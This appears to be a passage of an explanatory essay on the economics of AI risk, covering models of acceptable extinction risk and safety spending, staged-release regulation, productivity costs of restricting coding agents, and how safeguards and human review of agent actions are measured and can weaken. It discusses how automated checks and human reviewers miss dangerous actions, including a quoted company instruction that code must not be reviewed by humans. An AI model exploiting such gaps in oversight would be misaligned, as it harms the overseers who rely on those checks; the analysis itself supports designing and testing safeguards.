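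Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose in April 2026 to give only limited access to its Claude Mythos model so that it could learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recall in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that when they first presented their work, many people found such voluntary restraint implausible. In their model, a developer voluntarily chooses a limited test if it expects to suffer enough of the harm itself.

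These pressures matter most for losses the company could pay. To make the owners as careful about the $2 billion failure as its full size warrants, the pressures would have to lead them to treat their own $287 million loss as seven times as large. The same company could therefore be too strict about refunds and too lax about giving its agent access to systems that outsiders depend on.

### How much risk is growth worth?

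Several economists have priced the trade for society as a whole, with human extinction as the ruinous loss. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year society uses it, but each year also brings a 1% chance of extinction. Society chooses when to stop. It should continue as long as

*v* < *g*/δ

where *g* is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

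How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Under logarithmic utility, the preference that matches Kelly sizing, people would have to become 55 times richer before *v* reached 10, so society should use AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. A higher coefficient of risk aversion means stronger aversion, and logarithmic utility has a coefficient of 1. At a coefficient of 2, society should stop after 4.5 years and accept a total risk of 4%, and at 3 it should accept only 2%. If the annual risk of extinction is 2%, *g*/δ is only 5, already below *v*, so society shouldn't use AI at all in any of these cases.

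Jones also considers a risk that society takes only once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
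| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When the coefficient is above 1, satisfaction has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds little for people who are already well off. Longer lives don't run into this limit. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people can weigh those extra years directly against the years they would lose to extinction.

The last column depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that AI halves mortality, which is a scenario and not a forecast. The second is that a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and anyone who does should accept less risk.

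Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question but get much lower answers when risk aversion is above 1. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and that people discount the future at 3%. Society should then accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction under logarithmic utility, but only 0.28% with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5.

Much of the gap with Jones comes from the different values assigned to being alive today. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results match starting consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using Jones's value in their calculation would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The very low figure is therefore weaker evidence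 about risk aversion than it first appears.

### How much should society spend to reduce the risk?

In Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, society will develop AI anyway and must choose how much to spend on making it safer. If *s* is the best share of national income to spend, then

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8%, which already justifies spending nearly 2% of income a year.

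The full calculation gives much more. Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years and that spending could eventually remove half of this risk. Spending an entire year's income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of income a year for ten years, even if we place no value on future generations.

No data yet measure how well the spending would work, so Jones repeats the calculation 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of income a year. Spending at least 1% is best in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing is best in 33%, mainly where the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

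Growiec and Prettner calculate how much society would pay to remove the risk completely. In one case, there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance that an initially safe AI causes extinction 50 years later. Under logarithmic utility, with 30% growth and 3% discounting, people would give up 25% of their consumption every year, forever. Across the paper's range of growth and discount rates, the figure runs from 12% to 98%. These amounts are the most people would pay to remove the risk with certainty, so they don't measure how much a government should spend on research that may fail.

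An AI company would spend far less than either calculation suggests, because nearly all the benefit would go to other people. Jones concludes that the market outcome is almost certainly inefficient without intervention, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

### When delay brings information

In the models so far, society knows the size of the risk. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), society learns about the risk by waiting. In their example, AI has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Each industry decides when to adopt AI, and half of those using it when disaster strikes can't switch back. The estimated chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

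In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best plan is to adopt AI first in the industries where a disaster would do the least harm and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay sacrifices less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The model assumes that society is neutral about risk, so the only reason for caution is the chance to learn before doing something irreversible.

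Without regulation, companies adopt AI too quickly because they count only the damage they would suffer. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the industries that could do the most harm to others aren't always those with the most to lose. A separate tax for each industry could correct both errors, but the government would need to know the potential damage in each one. A simpler rule would bar the industries where AI is most dangerous from using it until a set date.

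The very slow adoption depends on assuming that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses AI. If people learn mainly by using AI, they learn little from a long wait, and a small trial is more valuable.

Guerreiro and colleagues build their policy around such trials. A developer can release its AI to everyone at once or test it on some users first, and it may consider the AI safer than the regulator does. A tax equal to the actual harm works if the two agree about the risk, but it fails if the developer is too optimistic, even when the developer could pay in full. Suppose the regulator puts the annual chance of the $2 billion failure at 1%, but the company believes it is 0.05%. The company then expects the gate to save it only $0.9 million a year in tax, so it won't spend $1.5 million on the gate.

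The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects, with a correction for the developer's optimism. But it can't observe what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their bills. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose limiting the number of users during a first stage, then having the regulator use the results to approve a full release or withdraw the product. This works whatever the developer believes. It also works under limited liability, which makes a tax on actual harm ineffective even when everyone agrees about the risk.

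The result holds only under the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the developer's lower estimate is right, the limits delay a useful product for no good reason. Testing has no value if the first release can't be reversed. A trial can also miss rare failures, because ruling out even a 1% annual chance of ruin takes about 300 company-years without ruin. Staged release is better suited to finding common faults while few people are exposed to them.

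### What carries over to one company

When a company goes bankrupt, its customers can find another supplier and its staff can find other jobs, so the bankruptcy usually harms society less than it harms the company. Nobody remains to recover after extinction, so society may reasonably accept a higher risk of one company's bankruptcy than of human extinction. The shares of national income in these models are also no guide to a company's safety budget, because they are based on the value of human lives.

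Risk aversion applies only partly to companies. Shareholders with small stakes in hundreds of companies have little reason to fear one failure, but they would notice if many failed at once, which could happen if the companies use a model with the same hidden flaw. Few companies would then be left to serve the customers of those that failed. Growiec and Prettner cite evolutionary research suggesting that a shared risk warrants more aversion than an equal individual risk. Yet a company choosing a model has little reason to consider the added danger of many companies failing together.

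As with longer lives, improving a company's chance of survival directly offsets a risk of ruin. If a company has a 6% annual chance of failing from ordinary troubles and its agent reduces that to 5%, the improvement cancels a 1% annual chance that the agent itself will ruin the company. Extra earnings would have to be large to make up for the same risk.

Waiting can also benefit one company more than it benefits society, because the company can learn from its competitors' failures without suffering them. But if every company waited, they would learn very little. A company that runs its own trial faces a smaller version of the regulator's problem, since the team that wants to use the agent may be more optimistic than the board. A fixed limit on what the agent can do during the trial protects the company even if the board does not know what the team really believes.

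## What do the measured costs leave out?

A board needs to know how many dollars a restriction costs, but most studies measure pull requests, benchmark scores or computing power. A company that converts those measurements into dollars can overestimate or underestimate the cost, depending on what the studies omit.

### More code, few more releases

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 before the announcement to 44.3 at the end of the study period.

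He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had gamed the target and found mostly real work. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. But they caution that none of this shows how much the added code was worth. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

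Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gains further towards the customer. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub users to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of output before |
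|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either the extra apps were poor or customers had not found them yet, and the data can't show which.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose a product depends equally on code and human work. If *x* is the amount of code and *h* the amount of human work, each relative to its starting level, this elasticity gives an output of

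(½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If an agent has quadrupled the code, a restriction that halves that amount lowers output by about 3%. A restriction that takes up 5% of people's working time lowers output by about 5%.

Counting pull requests therefore probably overstates the performance loss from an automated check, which mainly slows the agent. It may understate the loss from approval prompts, which use human attention, because that is scarcer than agent time. Anthropic reported a 25% increase in pull requests among users of its automated check. If the ratios in Demirer and colleagues' results apply, that might mean only 5% to 8% more releases.

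Overstated output also makes the agent look more valuable. Suppose the example company had estimated its added earnings from pull requests, and only a fifth of the gain reached customers. The gate would then cost $0.3 million a year instead of $1.5 million. The company would be worth about $231 million under full autonomy and about $253 million with the gate, compared with $250 million without an agent.

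The figure of a fifth may be too pessimistic. Demirer and colleagues did not cover enterprise software or programs that companies write for their own use, where a finished tool already has users waiting for it. Counting releases also misses any increase in the number of improvements in each release.

### Work that nobody attempts

A study that times an agent on permitted tasks can't measure the value of tasks that a restriction rules out. Results from He and colleagues suggest that such tasks matter. When managers adopted AI tools, their pull requests rose by about 86%, the largest increase of any group, apparently because people who had written little code began contributing more. If the company had banned the tools, a comparison of how quickly engineers finished their usual tasks would not have included that work.

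The amount of forgone work can also grow quickly while the restriction stays the same. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis. Human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3%.

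The 240 projects are worth more than $140,000 in total, according to the *Remote Labor Index* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That is about $580 each. At a success rate of 15.8%, an attempt yields about $92 of acceptable work on average, which is less than the $150 the Center allowed Claude Fable 5 to spend on each project. At 41.3%, an attempt yields about $240. A company that banned agents from such work might have lost nothing in July but a substantial amount by November.

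These figures are based on the assumption that agents do as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. That is plausible, because the Center found that success rates did not fall on projects that take people longer. But the company would also have to pay someone to identify the failures, which still make up more than half of the attempts. An automated judge would be a poor substitute, because the Center's accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%.

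Better test conditions account for some of the increase up to July. The Center gave the newer models stronger software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized drafts until they improved. Also, an agent that succeeds on freelance projects isn't necessarily a good employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch's regular work, including graphic design and research planning, and the two best scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

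The agents in the Center's tests worked inside a virtual machine, a kind of sandbox. The rising scores are therefore a reason to reconsider outright bans, but little evidence that companies should give agents access to live systems.

### How much time does a safeguard cost?

A safeguard that adds 25% to computing costs sounds expensive, but the price of AI is falling so fast that the same work will soon cost less even with the safeguard. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. If a safeguard raises computing costs by a share *s*, and costs fall by a factor of *k* each year, the price with the safeguard reaches today's unprotected price after

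ln(1 + *s*) / ln *k* years

For a 25% increase and a 13-fold annual fall, that is about one month. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used different data, including software engineering tests, and estimated a smaller annual fall of five- to tenfold.

| Added computing cost | Delay if prices fall 13-fold a year | Delay if prices fall fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as with Anthropic's newer classifiers | 1.4 days | 2.3 days |
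| 25% | 1.0 months | 1.7 months |
| 100%, as when a model attempts every task twice | 3.2 months | 5.2 months |

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, so falling prices would offset a 25% increase in about 0.6 to 1.7 months. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. One of their readers, Nils Lehr, points out that investors have allowed AI companies to operate at a loss, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy.

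A delay of a month or two matters little to most users, but the safeguard's dollar cost won't necessarily shrink. At He and colleagues' company, spending per developer rose twentyfold in nine months. A 25% surcharge on the Claude Code bill would have grown from about $10 to $214 per developer per month because the developers used the tool much more.

Even a short delay may hurt an AI developer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. If a safeguard raised the cost of that computing by 25%, Anthropic would have to spend about $10 billion more a year to do the same work. Or it could keep its budget fixed and do a fifth less computing, which would set it back about two months at that rate of growth. The best Remote Labor Index score rose by more than 25 points in about four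 months of 2026, so a two-month delay could put a developer noticeably behind its rivals.

This probably overstates the cost of most safeguards to developers, because a classifier that screens customers' conversations uses no computing during training. The conversion into time also works only for computing. Labor costs aren't falling 13-fold a year, so human approval will make up a growing share of the cost of using an agent safely.

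### Disasters that didn't happen

If the example company used the gate for ten years, it would give up $15 million in earnings and its chance of ruin would be 1.0% instead of 9.6%. The gate would therefore save about nine such companies in a hundred. The other 91 would have paid for it without any effect on their survival. Even the nine would see only a blocked action in a log, and might never learn that the action would have ruined them.

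An organization that relaxes a restriction may therefore see no harm even if the restriction was worth keeping. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. This is fair evidence that ordinary quality did not collapse. He and colleagues acknowledge that both measures miss incidents, undetected defects and code that is hard to maintain. Ruinous changes would also probably be too rare to appear in a record of this length.

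Tests of safeguards can also mislead by counting every dangerous action equally. Suppose a test contains 99 actions that would each cost $1,000 and one that would cost $10 million. A check that misses only the $10 million action has a miss rate of 1% but lets through 99% of the possible damage. A company that chose by miss rate would buy it over a check that catches only that action, which has a miss rate of 99% but lets through just 1% of the damage.

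The direction of this error depends on which actions a safeguard misses. The miss rate understates the safeguard's value if it is best at recognizing the most destructive commands, and overstates it if the most harmful actions it misses are unusual ones that look routine. Reporting the estimated loss from each miss would show which, though the result would depend heavily on a few large estimates.

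### Effects that take months to appear

At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools. The estimated gain was 51% after three months and 99% after nine. A trial that ended after three months would have recorded only about half of the later gain, and so understated the performance lost by keeping the tools from developers.

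He and colleagues think developers got more from the tools as they gained experience, but better models may explain part of the rise. Model releases coincided with a steep increase in use, and the researchers could not separate the two. When they tested an invented release in August 2025, its apparent effect was as large as those of the real ones. More conservative methods gave smaller gains, including an overall increase of about 46% at April 2026 levels of use. The study can't show how much of this learning depends on autonomy, since a developer may learn nearly as much from an agent that needs approval.

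Human review can weaken over the same months. As pull requests at the company more than tripled, the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the median reviewer approved roughly twice as many without comment. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a similar strain across organizations, where fatigue leads to shallow or skipped reviews. It quotes the instruction "Code must not be reviewed by humans," which the software company StrongDM gives its agents.

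The evidence from open-source AI projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that the human review rate for pull requests without signs of AI stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The clearest decline was among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, whose rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

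A short trial would miss this decline and overstate the protection from human review. If reviewers at the example company caught 95% of the ruinous failures they saw but looked at only 68% of the agent's actions, they would stop about 65% of all ruinous failures, barely above the 60% needed for full review to be better than no agent.

As well as paying less attention, reviewers might lose the skill to recognize a bad change. He and colleagues cite a warning that long reliance on AI can erode such skills, but their own data cover reviewing habits, not ability.

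### A study that would measure both sides

A company could measure the cost and benefit of restrictions by randomly assigning permission levels to its teams for a year. Some teams would approve each action, some would use an automated check, and others would let the agent act freely within a sandbox. Random assignment would avoid the self-selection in Anthropic's comparisons. Every team would use the same models at the same time, so a new release would affect them all.

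Assigning permission levels to whole teams is better than assigning them to single sessions, because team members share reviewers and learn from one another. The company should balance the groups by the age of their code. At the company in He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in newer projects and 12% in older ones, so an uneven split could hide the effect of the permissions. The company should also compare teams by the level they were assigned, even if some bypass it, so that the results include the effect of bypassing.

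The main outcome would be business value, such as revenue, customers' use of new features and the cost of support, minus spending on AI and staff time. Before the assignment, each team would list the projects it wanted to attempt. The company could then see which projects each group completed, abandoned or never started, and use this to estimate the value of work that a restriction prevented.

To measure the benefit, the company would log every near miss in which an action got past at least one barrier. It would use the same automatic logging for every team, since people who approve each action might otherwise notice and report more problems. Engineers from outside the teams would estimate how much each near miss could have cost, using records with approval prompts and other clues to the team's permission level removed. Two engineers should grade each case independently to show how much the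 estimates depend on who makes them.

A study comparing two permission levels would need about 70 near misses in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that one level halves their rate, if the two groups were the same size and the incidents were independent. Agents' errors tend to cluster, so the study would probably need several times as many.

Differences in business value would be harder to detect. Suppose the value teams produce varies by 30% around the average and has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous year's results. With 30 teams at each level, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 13%. Detecting a 5% difference would take about 200 teams at each level, so several companies would probably have to pool their results.

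The company shouldn't expose itself to ruin for the experiment. It could cap payments, keep backups that no agent can reach and ban the most dangerous actions in every group. The study would then measure what approval prompts and automated checks add to those protections, but not the value of the protections themselves. To estimate the chance of ruin, the company would still need to combine its near misses with separate tests of how often the caps and backups fail.
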